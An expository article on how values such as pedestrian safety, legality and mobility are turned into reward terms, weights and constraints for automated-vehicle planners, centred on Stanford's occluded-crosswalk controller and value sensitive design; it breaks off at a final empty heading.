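# Turning human values into reward functions for automated vehicles

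## Automated driving as an optimisation problem

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving. It uses measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to calculate, many times a second, how hard to accelerate, brake and steer. In many designs it does this by optimisation. Engineers write a formula that scores every possible course of driving, and the software searches for the course with the best score. Anything the engineers want the vehicle to respect, from the speed limit to the patience of a waiting pedestrian, has to be included in that formula or in the limits on which courses the software may choose. These are values in the ordinary sense of things people consider important in how others treat them or in how they live.

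One everyday case illustrates most of what the field has to describe. A car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a two-lane street. A parked truck hides part of a crosswalk 40 metres ahead. Someone may be standing behind the truck, about to step out, though usually nobody is. Slowing to a crawl every time would delay the passengers and the traffic behind them, almost always unnecessarily, but if the car always kept its speed, it would eventually meet a person it could not stop for. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes a speed controller built for this situation and tested on a closed course.

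### States, actions, rewards and costs

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, where the truck stands, and whether a person is behind it. An action is what the car does at one step, such as braking or holding its speed. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Slow to 6 m/s whenever something hides part of a crosswalk" is a simple policy. The resulting path, together with the car's speed over time, is a trajectory.

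A reward function gives a number to each step of driving, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the whole drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a sum over the steps of a trajectory:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}, \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here G is the return, T is the number of states in the trajectory, and each r is the reward that the function R gives for taking action a in state s and arriving in the next state. Because the outcome of any drive is partly random, they score a policy by its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it could produce.

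Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car receives −1 for every second, +20 for clearing the crosswalk and −100 for failing to yield to someone on it. A fast policy takes 4 seconds, for a return of 16 if nobody is there and −84 if somebody is. A slow policy takes 6 seconds, for a return of 14 if nobody is there. If somebody is, the car stops and waits another 4 seconds, for a return of 10. If the chance of a person behind the truck is 5%, the slow policy has a higher expected return (0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 10 = 13.8) than the fast one (0.95 × 16 + 0.05 × (−84) = 11).

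Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, maximises reward. Control engineers and motion planners minimise cost instead. Knox and colleagues explain that the two are the same quantity with opposite signs, so a reward of −100 is a cost of 100. The slow policy above has an expected cost of −13.8 and the fast one −11. The policy with the highest return therefore also has the lowest cost, and the choice of term does not affect what the vehicle respects.

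### Weights and constraints

A cost function usually has several terms, and a weight sets how much each counts against the others. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example from steering:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here e is the car's distance from its desired path at each of N points, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are the weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift a little further from that path.

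Some objectives are hard to express as costs. An engineer could make a collision a million times as costly as a jerk of the steering wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that costs of such different sizes can cause mathematical problems and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They prefer a constraint, a condition that an action must satisfy regardless of the reward lost. If the constraint is to avoid a pedestrian, the car considers only paths that do so, even if another path would give a smoother ride. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, the view in ethics that judges acts by their outcomes, and constraints to deontology, which holds that some rules bind whatever the outcome.

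Constraints can conflict, leaving no action that satisfies all of them. A common remedy is the soft constraint, which can be violated when necessary, but only at a very high penalty. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car stopped and stayed there when the lane boundaries were hard constraints. In a passing zone, where crossing the divider carried a low weight, it went round the obstacle on the left.

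### Planning ahead

Model predictive control means planning a few seconds ahead by optimisation, carrying out the first step, then planning again. *LA-RL* (2025), which uses the method inside a highway-driving system, gives the standard form. At time t the planner looks for the control inputs u that minimise

$$q_N(x_{t+N}) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} q(x_{t+k}, u_{t+k})$$

where x is the state, q the cost of each step and q_N a final cost for where the plan ends. The planned motion must follow a model of how the car moves, stay within its physical limits and keep clear of obstacles. A planner that looks 3 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second computes thirty inputs, applies the first and throws away the other twenty-nine. This looks wasteful, but the next plan starts from a fresh measurement, which is how the method corrects its own errors, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.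 The horizon matters too. At 10 m/s, 3 seconds is 30 metres, so a crosswalk 40 metres away affects the plan only if the final cost takes account of it.

Looking ahead does not solve the problem of the truck, because the planner cannot observe the full state. Engineers handle this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions when part of the state is hidden. It has states, actions and rewards as before, plus the probabilities of moving from one state to another and of making each observation. The vehicle bases its actions on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given all past actions and observations. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a POMDP to model a car near a possibly hidden pedestrian, with uncertainty about both whether anyone is there and what that person intends.

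The belief changes with each observation. Say it starts at 5% for a person behind the truck, and each sweep of the laser scanner has a 40% chance of catching the feet of anyone standing there (and never reports feet that do not exist). After one empty sweep Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95} \approx 0.031$$

and after two, about 0.019. In the example with returns, the fast and the slow policy break even at a probability of about 0.021. So two empty sweeps are enough to tip the choice from slow to fast, if the sweeps are independent, which two glances past the same truck may well not be. Exact solutions are seldom within reach for realistic POMDPs. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) has only three actions (stop, yield and go) and still needs an approximate solver.

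### Where the reward enters

Automated driving systems can use a reward function at different stages. In online planning, such as model predictive control, the car optimises while it drives. In reinforcement learning, the program drives during training, usually in simulation. The reward function scores the results, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its expected return stops improving. The finished policy can then run without computing the reward. In a third arrangement, a planner generates candidate trajectories and scores each one, and the car follows the best. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner of this kind, whose scores combine total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility and a limit on personal risk, with weights that follow regional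 guidelines.

Some designs combine these approaches. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), for example, pairs reinforcement learning with model predictive control. The choice of design affects how quickly someone can change what a vehicle respects. A new weight in an online planner takes effect at the next planning step, while a new weight in a training reward generally has no effect until someone retrains the policy.

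### How a weight sets a priority

Let the car choose one constant speed v for the last 40 metres before the crosswalk, and let its cost be

$$J(v) = w_T \cdot \frac{40}{v} + w_P \cdot 0.05 \cdot v^2$$

The first term is the passengers' time in seconds. The second is the risk to a pedestrian. It multiplies the 5% probability the car assigns to someone being there by the square of the speed, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. Speed squared is a measurable proxy for harm, which the car cannot measure. The numbers are again invented. With w_T fixed at 1, the costs of four speeds are as follows.

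| Weight on pedestrian risk (w_P) | 4 m/s | 6 m/s | 8 m/s | 10 m/s | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 | 4 m/s |
| 2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 6 m/s |
| 1 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8 m/s |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 10 m/s |

The rows differ only in the weight on the pedestrian. From the top row to the bottom, the passengers save 6 seconds, but the car's stopping distance grows from 1.3 metres to 8.3, assuming braking at 6 m/s² and ignoring reaction time. A constraint that the car must be able to stop within 6 metres rules out 10 m/s whatever the weight, so even the lowest weight gives 8 m/s.

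There is no neutral setting to fall back on. If v can take any value, calculus gives the best speed as

$$v^* = \left(\frac{400\, w_T}{w_P}\right)^{1/3}$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A programmer who leaves both at 1, meaning to favour nobody, gets 7.4 m/s. If the same programmer enters speed in km/h in the risk term and leaves time in seconds, that term grows almost thirteenfold and the best speed falls to 3.1 m/s. Omitting the risk term altogether amounts to a weight of zero, and the car then goes as fast as its other limits allow. In each case somebody has settled how much a passenger's second counts against a pedestrian's risk, possibly without noticing.

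Many groups have an interest in how a reward function weights its objectives. Knox and colleagues, who found flaws in most of the published reward functions they examined, list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and society at large. They expect the proper weights to differ from region to region. Developers cannot derive the weights from the engineering. *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a vehicle can always drive as safely as possible or always follow the law but cannot always do both, so its developer has to choose.

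### Everyday driving and the trolley problem

Much of the public debate about the ethics of automated vehicles has started from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The best-known version for cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world to choose between staying on course and swerving in thirteen fatal dilemmas. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the experiment's creators acknowledged that these dilemmas assumed perfect recognition of everyone involved and perfect knowledge of who would live or die.

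Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to argue that the trolley problem is the wrong model for automated driving, because a vehicle makes a long series of choices from probabilities, while the bystander at the switch makes one choice with a certain result. She adds that a learning system could master such dilemmas only through many rehearsals with the right answer specified in advance, and philosophers have not agreed on that answer.

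Another reason is scale, because a manufacturer decides how to approach the hidden crosswalk once for every car that runs the software, while a human driver decides afresh each time. *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher's article in The Conversation, recounts how he joined engineers at Stanford expecting to discuss whose life to save, and found them asking how a car should approach a crosswalk. The article observes that no car moving faster than walking pace can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is too slow for a transport system. Some higher speed therefore has to be accepted as safe enough. Crash-avoidance benchmarks do not help much in choosing that speed. Everyone gains when a car avoids a crash, as *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana,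 Calvert and colleagues, 2025) notes, but at the crosswalk one party gains at another's expense.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for setting trolley cases aside, including the argument that they will not happen. He is right that rare events do occur across millions of cars, and that the software will do something when they do. But dilemmas do not need a separate method. In Gerdes and Thornton's terms, a dilemma is a problem in which no action meets every constraint, so the weights on breaking each constraint decide what the car does. A milder version occurs whenever a car has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a collision. Working out the weights for everyday driving therefore helps with dilemmas, whereas an answer to the trolley problem does not determine how fast a car should approach a crosswalk.

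### Five values

Safety and travel time already have a place in most driving objectives. Ethical aims are harder to include because, as *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes, they are difficult to define objectively and so to measure. Five of them have drawn attempts at a formula or have an obvious bearing on one:

- Respect for traffic law: keeping to the rules of the road, and departing from them only for reasons that the law or the public would accept.
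- Fairness: sharing risk, delay and other burdens among road users in a way that does not put some of them at an unjustified disadvantage.
- Reciprocity: giving way and making room for others, as the vehicle depends on others to do for it.
- Trust and transparency: letting people see what the vehicle is about to do and why, so that they rely on it as far as its performance warrants and no further.
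- The autonomy of occupants: leaving the people in the vehicle a real say over their own journey. (Engineers often call the vehicle itself "autonomous", which is a different use of the word.)

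## Value sensitive design and the crosswalk controller

Before any of these five definitions can go into a cost function, someone has to work out what the value requires in a particular place, such as a half-hidden crosswalk, and then find quantities that a car can measure. Value sensitive design is a method for organising that work. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for information technology, and one of their case studies concerned cookies and informed consent in web browsers. Engineers have since applied it to vehicles.

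### Stakeholders, investigations and tensions

Value sensitive design starts with the stakeholders, meaning everyone a technology affects. Direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. At the crosswalk, the car's passengers are direct stakeholders, and the person behind the truck and the driver following the car are indirect ones. The distinction matters because manufacturers usually design for their customers, which can leave out indirect stakeholders such as the person behind the truck.

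*Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) describes three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers and other experts list the stakeholders, define the values at stake and look for conflicts. Empirical investigations use social science methods such as interviews to check these results and find out which value people put first when two conflict. Technical investigations examine how a device's properties help or hinder a value. For the crosswalk, engineers might measure how much of the kerb a roof-mounted scanner can detect past a parked truck, since this limits how fast the car can safely go.

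Designers who use the method call a conflict between values a value tension. Such a tension may arise even when both sides hold the same value. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) points out that pedestrians and passengers both want mobility, but neither can maximise theirs without reducing the other's. According to AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), engineers typically optimise automated vehicles for safety and efficiency, and do not design them to deal explicitly with such conflicts.

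Designers repeat the investigations because the results of one can overturn those of another. Graubohm and colleagues give the example of a passenger health monitor. Designers may expect passengers to worry about privacy, but only empirical work can establish whether they do, and how much. If privacy matters more to some users than to others, engineers can leave the monitor off until a user agrees to it. If no available technology can serve the values in question, designers have to revise what the vehicle is supposed to do.

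### From a value to a reward term

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes the way down from a value to a design as a value hierarchy. The value is at the top. Below it come norms, which are rules or goals that serve the value, and below those come design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to test. Each level exists for the sake of the one above it. (Graubohm and colleagues use the same phrase for a ranking of values by importance, which is a different thing.)

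A reward function adds one more level at the bottom. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), for example, pedestrian safety becomes one of the reward terms for a car approaching a hidden crosswalk.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | The safety of pedestrians |
| Norm | Do not drive fast where you cannot see whether someone is crossing |
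| Design requirement | Stay at or below 6 m/s while the view is blocked |
| Reward term | −5 for exceeding 6 m/s while the view is blocked |

Each step down involves a choice that the level above leaves open. Pedestrian safety would equally support the norm that a car must always be able to stop before the crosswalk, and the norm in the table would equally support a limit of 5 m/s. The last step also replaces a prohibition with a penalty. The requirement forbids driving faster than 6 m/s, but under the reward term the car will do so whenever it gains more than 5 by speeding, so an engineer who wants a prohibition needs a constraint.

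Some detail is lost as well, because the penalty is the same at 7 m/s as at 10 m/s, even though the car needs about twice the distance to stop from the higher speed.

Not every requirement becomes a reward term. Graubohm and colleagues translate privacy into the requirement that the vehicle delete passengers' health data after the ride. A programmer can implement that directly, without deciding how many seconds of travel time a deletion is worth.

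### The crosswalk model

The 2018 crosswalk study mentioned at the start applied a modified form of value sensitive design to one decision, how fast to approach. Thornton and colleagues worked with safety, legality and mobility, reasoning that human drivers balance these values and that the public will probably judge automated vehicles by similar ones. These values are a reasonable start, but they leave out others, such as fairness, that people may expect more of a manufacturer than of an individual driver. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues built a rival controller for a similar crossing in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019). They name the stakeholders as the vehicle's occupants, pedestrians and other vehicles in traffic.

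Thornton's preliminary paper, from which the 6 m/s term comes, gives a complete model with numbers. (They apply to that early version, and the controllers that ran on a real car may have used others.) The setting is a two-lane road modelled on one at Stanford, where a large parked vehicle hides a crosswalk. A model predictive controller does the steering and has a single path around the parked vehicle. A POMDP decides only how fast the car follows that path. It has these parts:

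- The state consists of the car's speed (0 to 10 m/s in steps of 1), its distance along a 60-metre path (in steps of half a metre) and whether a pedestrian is crossing. This makes fewer than 3,000 combinations.
- The action is a percentage of the desired speed, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.
- The observations are the number of places the laser scanner cannot see and whether a separate detector reports a pedestrian. To get the first, the software divides the road into small tiles, three to the metre, reaching 70 metres ahead and 8 metres to each side. It marks each tile as occupied, free or out of sight, and counts the last kind.
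- The reward is +100 for reaching the end of the path, −50 for any action other than stopping while a pedestrian is crossing, and −5 for exceeding 6 m/s while the view is blocked. Everything else scores zero.

The +100 reward represents mobility. The −50 penalty covers both legality and safety, since yielding is a legal duty and also prevents collisions, which have no separate penalty. There is also no penalty for time, so waiting does not directly reduce the car's reward. Checking whether these rewards rank whole drives sensibly requires a separate calculation.

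To find a policy, Thornton used an approximate method with the name QMDP. It first works out, for every state s and action a, the return the car could expect if it could see everything. Call this number α. The car then averages these numbers over its belief b, the probability it gives to each state, and picks the best action:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_a(s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full speed is worth 90 if nobody is crossing and 20 if somebody is, while half speed is worth 85 if nobody is crossing and 80 if somebody is. At a 5% chance of a pedestrian, full speed averages 86.5 and half speed 84.75, so the car stays at full speed. At 10%, the averages are 83 and 84.5, so it slows down. The car switches to half speed when the chance rises above about 7.7%.

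QMDP simplifies planning by assuming that the car will know the full state after its next step. Thornton considers this suitable because choosing a speed does not gather information. That is debatable, since a human driver who creeps forward to look past a truck's bumper is using speed to gather information. QMDP assigns no value to doing this because it assumes that the car will have the information after the next step anyway.

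### A near miss and a stuck car

Thornton compared the POMDP in simulation with two simpler controllers, an oracle and a baseline. The oracle had perfect sensing, including the pedestrian's location at all times. The baseline lowered the car's speed in proportion to the number of tiles out of sight. The simulations placed a pedestrian on the crosswalk, either behind the parked vehicle or in plain view.

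| Controller | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Goes round the parked vehicle and yields | The same |
| Baseline | Slows down, speeds up again and narrowly misses the pedestrian | Stops at the crosswalk |
| POMDP | Slows to about 2 m/s and gets stuck behind the parked vehicle | Barely gets round, then stops at the crosswalk after an uneven approach |

The near miss came 7.8 seconds into the run. The baseline treated unseen tiles as a reason to slow down but never as places where a person might be, so it sped back up after steering past the obstruction. Thornton notes that the baseline could be tuned further, but probably only to fit this one scene.

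The POMDP failed in the opposite direction, to the detriment of its passengers and any traffic behind them. Part of the cause was outside the reward function. The steering planner looks a shorter distance ahead when the car is slower, so at 2 m/s it could no longer find a path around the parked vehicle, and by the end of the run the car was too close to get past. Neither controller's steering or speed control was faulty on its own. The problem came from connecting the two, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the list of values or the three rewards.

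The car's beliefs also made it cautious. Thornton started with a uniform belief, which gives a 50% chance that someone is crossing, ten times the 5% in the earlier example. Observations then did little to lower that chance. The model gave a detection a 50% chance when nobody was crossing, and raised that chance by 30% when somebody was. If that means 30 percentage points, to 80%, one scan without a detection lowers the chance that someone is crossing from 50% to 29%. A detector that found 80% of pedestrians and never gave a false alarm would lower it to 17%. Thornton put a better observation model first among the improvements to make.

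This result complicates the idea that values enter a vehicle through its reward function. With the penalty for failing to yield fixed at −50, the car's behaviour can still range from reckless to timid, depending on its belief about the space behind the truck.

### Later versions of the controller

Thornton's doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two rounds of value sensitive design for the crosswalk. In both rounds, Thornton used a POMDP and ran the speed controller in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

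Kapania and colleagues describe the dissertation's model in a form that is richer than the preliminary one. Its state adds the car's previous acceleration and the pedestrian's posture, which can be distracted, walking or stopped. The reward now has four terms:

$$r = g_{\text{legality}} + g_{\text{safety}} + g_{\text{efficient}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

The legality and safety terms encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. The efficiency term rewards speed when there is no pedestrian, so delay now reduces the reward, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt changes of acceleration. An engineer can tell each term's purpose from its name, although the legality and safety terms encourage the same behaviour.

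Kapania and colleagues turned the dissertation's specifications into a controller that uses rules instead of a reward function. It switches between four modes (normal driving, yielding, hard braking and speeding up to clear the crosswalk) according to rules about distance and time. Smoothness, for example, becomes a limit of 2 m/s² on normal braking, which the car may exceed only to avoid a collision. The same specifications can therefore lead to a sum of rewards or to a set of rules with a built-in priority order, and value sensitive design does not determine which one to use.

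They simulated 750 crossings with each controller for a pedestrian entering from the car's side of the road. Here the pedestrian was visible, and the uncertainty was about when that person would step out. Both controllers kept a safe distance throughout. The POMDP braked earlier and more gently in some cases, but it also slowed for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, because it allowed for the chance that they might not wait. The rule-based car kept its speed until somebody moved. Kapania and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, as one would expect, since their specification tells the car to yield only once a crossing has begun. A pedestrian at the kerb might see the slower car as the more considerate one. (The comparison used their own implementation of the POMDP, with the posture fixed at "stopped", so it may not show the original at its best.)

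In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) also addressed the hidden pedestrian, and they reduced excessive caution by adding a separate emergency braking system. Their POMDP handles ordinary driving and brakes at up to 4 m/s². The emergency system takes over when a collision is otherwise unavoidable and can brake at up to 10 m/s². This backup lets the planner pass an obstruction faster without causing more accidents. The model is also far more detailed than Thornton's, with about 1.5 million states that include the pedestrian's position, speed and direction.

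The reward penalises collisions, departures from a target speed of 50 km/h, drifting from the centre of the lane, and each use of the accelerator, brakes or steering. Schratter and colleagues chose these penalties by search rather than deriving them from first principles, testing many settings in simulated scenarios based on the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. They added a hidden crosswalk with nobody at it, because a car that always crawls would pass a test made up only of dangerous situations. Among the settings that produced no collisions, they chose the one with the highest average speed. This selection rule puts safety before speed, even though the reward function itself is a weighted sum.

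One of the settings in the search was the probability that a pedestrian appears. Including it makes engineering sense because it had a large effect on both collisions and speed, but doing so blurs the line between the car's estimates and its priorities. In the earlier cost formula for approaching the crosswalk, the weight on pedestrian risk multiplies this probability, so doubling either has the same effect. Once engineers adjust the probability to get the behaviour they want, it is no longer purely an estimate of how often people step out, and someone who checks only the weights will miss part of the value judgement.

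### The engineers' workshop

In 2016 the United States road safety agency, NHTSA, asked companies to explain voluntarily how their automated vehicles met fifteen design requirements. One requirement covered "ethical considerations", meaning conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations replied that it was unclear how to meet it in practice, and the agency dropped it a year later. Millar and colleagues, who include Thornton and Gerdes, set out to provide a procedure. Value sensitive design doesn't prescribe how designers should apply it, and Millar and colleagues thought that busy engineers would reject such an open-ended method. They turned it into a four-hour workshop with fixed steps and refined it in seven trial sessions.

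They then ran it with sixteen people from companies in the automated vehicle industry, mostly engineers, in groups of three or four. The task again involved a crosswalk. A car is 100 feet away on a road with a 25 mph limit, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% probability of stepping out. Each group received the California law on crosswalks and curves for stopping distance and injury.

A car travelling at the limit (11.2 m/s) needs about 31 metres to stop at a comfortable 2 m/s², slightly more than 100 feet (30.5 metres). The car therefore has to either start braking now for someone who will probably stay on the kerb or risk having to brake hard later.

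The groups first proposed solutions without guidance. They then listed stakeholders (they were encouraged to find at least twenty), chose three to five, and wrote down goals and values for each. Next they described tensions by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …" and tried to resolve one. Millar and colleagues offered three ways to resolve a tension. A team can dissolve it, for example by building a footbridge so that nobody has to wait. It can compromise, so that each value is partly satisfied, or make a tradeoff, by which they mean satisfying one value at the expense of the other.

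These options correspond closely to the tools of a motion planner. Weights produce compromises, while constraints and priority orders produce tradeoffs in this sense. Dissolving a tension usually means changing the road, the sensors or the purpose of the vehicle, so an engineer who thinks only about the reward function won't consider it.

Participants said that the exercise widened their view of the problem and that they could use parts of it at work. Some groups had named the pedestrian and the occupant at the outset, but their lists grew much longer once the workshop began. Several people found values harder to name than stakeholders. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one session with no comparison group, and mostly from what participants told the people who had designed the framework. The study did not test whether cars designed this way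 drive differently.

### The family vehicle

Graubohm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, used the method on autoELF, an automated family car planned as one of four prototypes in a German research project. The car was to carry children and elderly people travelling alone, with operators in a control room to help if something went wrong. The researchers focused less on driving than on the other things a parent does at the wheel, such as making sure that children get out safely or stopping them from changing the destination.

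The design team had previously considered only the passengers' point of view. The conceptual investigation gave them ten groups of stakeholders, among them developers, maintenance staff, control-room operators, politicians and environmental associations. They also divided the users into passengers and indirect users, such as parents who order a ride for a child. For each planned function they then recorded which values it would serve and which it would impair:

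| Function | Serves | Impairs |
|---|---|---|
| Letting people in and out only at suitable places | Safety, accessibility, simplicity, traceability | Mobility, freedom, efficiency |
| Limiting the rights of some passengers, such as minors | Safety, trust | Mobility, freedom, privacy |
| Video supervision of the interior | Safety, efficiency, traceability, transparency | Freedom, trust, privacy, ownership |

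Graubohm and colleagues explain in their text who gains and who loses, which a table like this does not show. Preventing a child from changing the destination mostly serves the parents' concerns about safety and trust, but it limits the child's freedom. They also found that stopping only at suitable places could raise or lower trust, because passengers might appreciate getting out somewhere safe or might feel trapped while the car looks for a spot.

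The results were preliminary, since the designers drew up the lists themselves and had not yet interviewed stakeholders. Their prediction that passengers put safety before the look and feel of the interior is plausible, but the interviews are needed to answer harder questions, such as how much video supervision a grandparent will accept. The team planned to let each family choose its own settings for some of these questions, so that the developers would not have to pick one ranking for everybody. This works for a camera inside the car but would not work for the speed past a hidden crosswalk, because the person at risk there is not a member of the family.

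In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) use value sensitive design to address the opacity of automated vehicles' decisions. They argue that stakeholders' values matter all the more when people cannot see how a system decides.

### Does the method say which values count?

A team that follows every step of value sensitive design ends up with a long list of values and no rule for removing any of them. The method defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. That includes a passenger's enjoyment of speed, and also profit, which Millar and colleagues list as an example. The method can therefore describe a conflict between a pedestrian's safety and a manufacturer's profit, but it gives no reason to favour the pedestrian.

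The workshop participants ran into a version of this problem. One complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders" and worried that personal morals or bias would determine the choice. Millar and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out such guidance so that groups would not simply pick the most obvious stakeholders. They accept that this forced people to make uncomfortable decisions, but they think engineers benefit from practice in making and justifying them, and they never intended the framework as a formula for answering ethical questions. They still planned to address the complaint in a later version.

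Two features of the method offer some further protection against bias. First, *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, explains that practitioners distinguish the designers' values from those of the stakeholders and from those the technology explicitly supports. This makes a team more likely to notice when it has written its own preferences into the car. Second, stakeholders can rank the values themselves in empirical investigations. But a ranking only records what people prefer, and preferences are difficult to measure with surveys. If passengers outnumber pedestrians in the sample and vote for speed, the risk to the pedestrians is no more acceptable than before.

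The Stanford work drew on moral philosophy from outside value sensitive design. Thornton's dissertation keeps the pairing of constraints with deontology and costs with consequentialism. It adds virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person, to help set the relative weights of following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. An experiment with a double yellow line showed the effects of different choices. This kind of philosophy can rule out some weights, such as zero for a pedestrian's safety, but it helps much less in choosing between weights of 1 and 2, which in the earlier table led to crosswalk approach speeds of 8 m/s and 6 m/s.

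The objection is therefore correct that two careful teams could follow the method, consult the same stakeholders and still set different speeds. The method needs an added argument about which values should prevail, but the investigations are still useful. Unlike the programmer who left both weights at 1, a team that has written down the tension between the passenger's time and the pedestrian's safety knows that it is weighing that safety against time, and a regulator can ask why it chose 6 m/s and not 5.

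## Respect for traffic law

For some driving decisions, a legislature has already weighed travel time against safety and set a rule, such as a speed limit or a road marking. Respecting these rules could mean three things for an automated vehicle: never breaking them, breaking them rarely when the gain is large enough, or serving their purpose, which nearly always means obeying them but occasionally means departing from them.

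Each meaning has its own mathematical form. Let J be the cost of a trajectory in time, comfort and other factors besides the law, and let n be the number of seconds the car spends breaking a particular rule.

| Meaning of respect | Form | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Never break the rule | Constraint | Minimises J, subject to n = 0 |
| Break it rarely and at a price | Penalty | Minimises J + w·n |
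| Do what the rule is for | Penalty with exceptions | Minimises J + w(s)·n |

In the last row, the weight w depends on the situation s. It is very high in ordinary driving and drops to zero or near zero when an exception applies, such as crossing a line to avoid hitting someone. An engineer can also write this form as a constraint that does not apply under stated conditions.

Penalizing violations does not guarantee that they will be rare. Suppose that a full stop at a stop sign adds 4 seconds to a trip, and that the reward function subtracts 1 for each second and 3 for rolling through. On an empty road, the car then rolls through every stop sign, because its reward is 1 higher each time than if it had stopped. If the penalty is 5, it stops at all of them. The frequency of violations depends on how often the time saved outweighs the penalty, which no one can determine from the penalty's weight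 alone.

### An obstacle and a double yellow line

On American roads, a double yellow line means drivers must not cross into the oncoming lane. Stanford engineers, including Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, have studied how ethical theories can guide controller design for situations where such rules conflict with other aims. Thornton's dissertation describes an experiment in which a real car steered by model predictive control met an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line.

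The Stanford engineers pair duty-based ethics with constraints and outcome-based ethics with costs, but this doesn't determine the weights. To choose them, Gerdes and Thornton turn to virtue ethics and ask what a good driver in a particular role would care about. An automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, while an automated ambulance might keep farther from pedestrians and other vehicles, in keeping with the medical oath to do no harm. With different weights, the two vehicles could take different paths round the same obstacle even if they ran the same software.

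In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations of a blocked lane, a car that treated lane boundaries as hard constraints stopped and lengthened the obstruction for everyone behind it. A low weight on the centre line let the car pass the obstruction. Where the car could not see oncoming traffic in time, they kept that weight high and let the car use the right shoulder, either at speed or only after stopping. Avoiding collisions remained a constraint, so the low weight never sent the car into the path of another vehicle.

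### How long to wait

WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode* raises the question of how long a car should wait behind a stalled vehicle before crossing the line. If the rule against crossing is a constraint, the car waits until the obstacle moves, however long that takes. With a penalty instead, the car can weigh crossing against waiting. Suppose the penalty is 50 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of waiting, and passing the vehicle takes 4 seconds. The total penalty for crossing is then 200, so the car crosses once it expects to wait more than 200 seconds.

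Most of the difficulty comes from the expected wait. Suppose that crossing the line carries a penalty equal to 200 seconds of delay, and that 90% of the vans that block a lane leave after 30 seconds, while the other 10% have broken down and stay for half an hour. The average wait is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 207 seconds, so a car that compares only crossing now with waiting until the van leaves will cross at once. It would do much better to wait 30 seconds and cross only if the van is still there, since the delay and penalty would then average 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 50 seconds. A patient human driver does roughly this. The car will find this policy only if its planner accounts for what it will learn by waiting.

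The planning horizon can also turn a penalty into a constraint by accident. If the planner has a 10-second horizon, it calculates a cost of 10 for waiting and 200 for crossing, and it gets the same two numbers every time it replans. The car never crosses, although its designers allowed it to. To avoid this, they have to include the rest of the expected wait in the final cost.

### Should cars break rules as people do?

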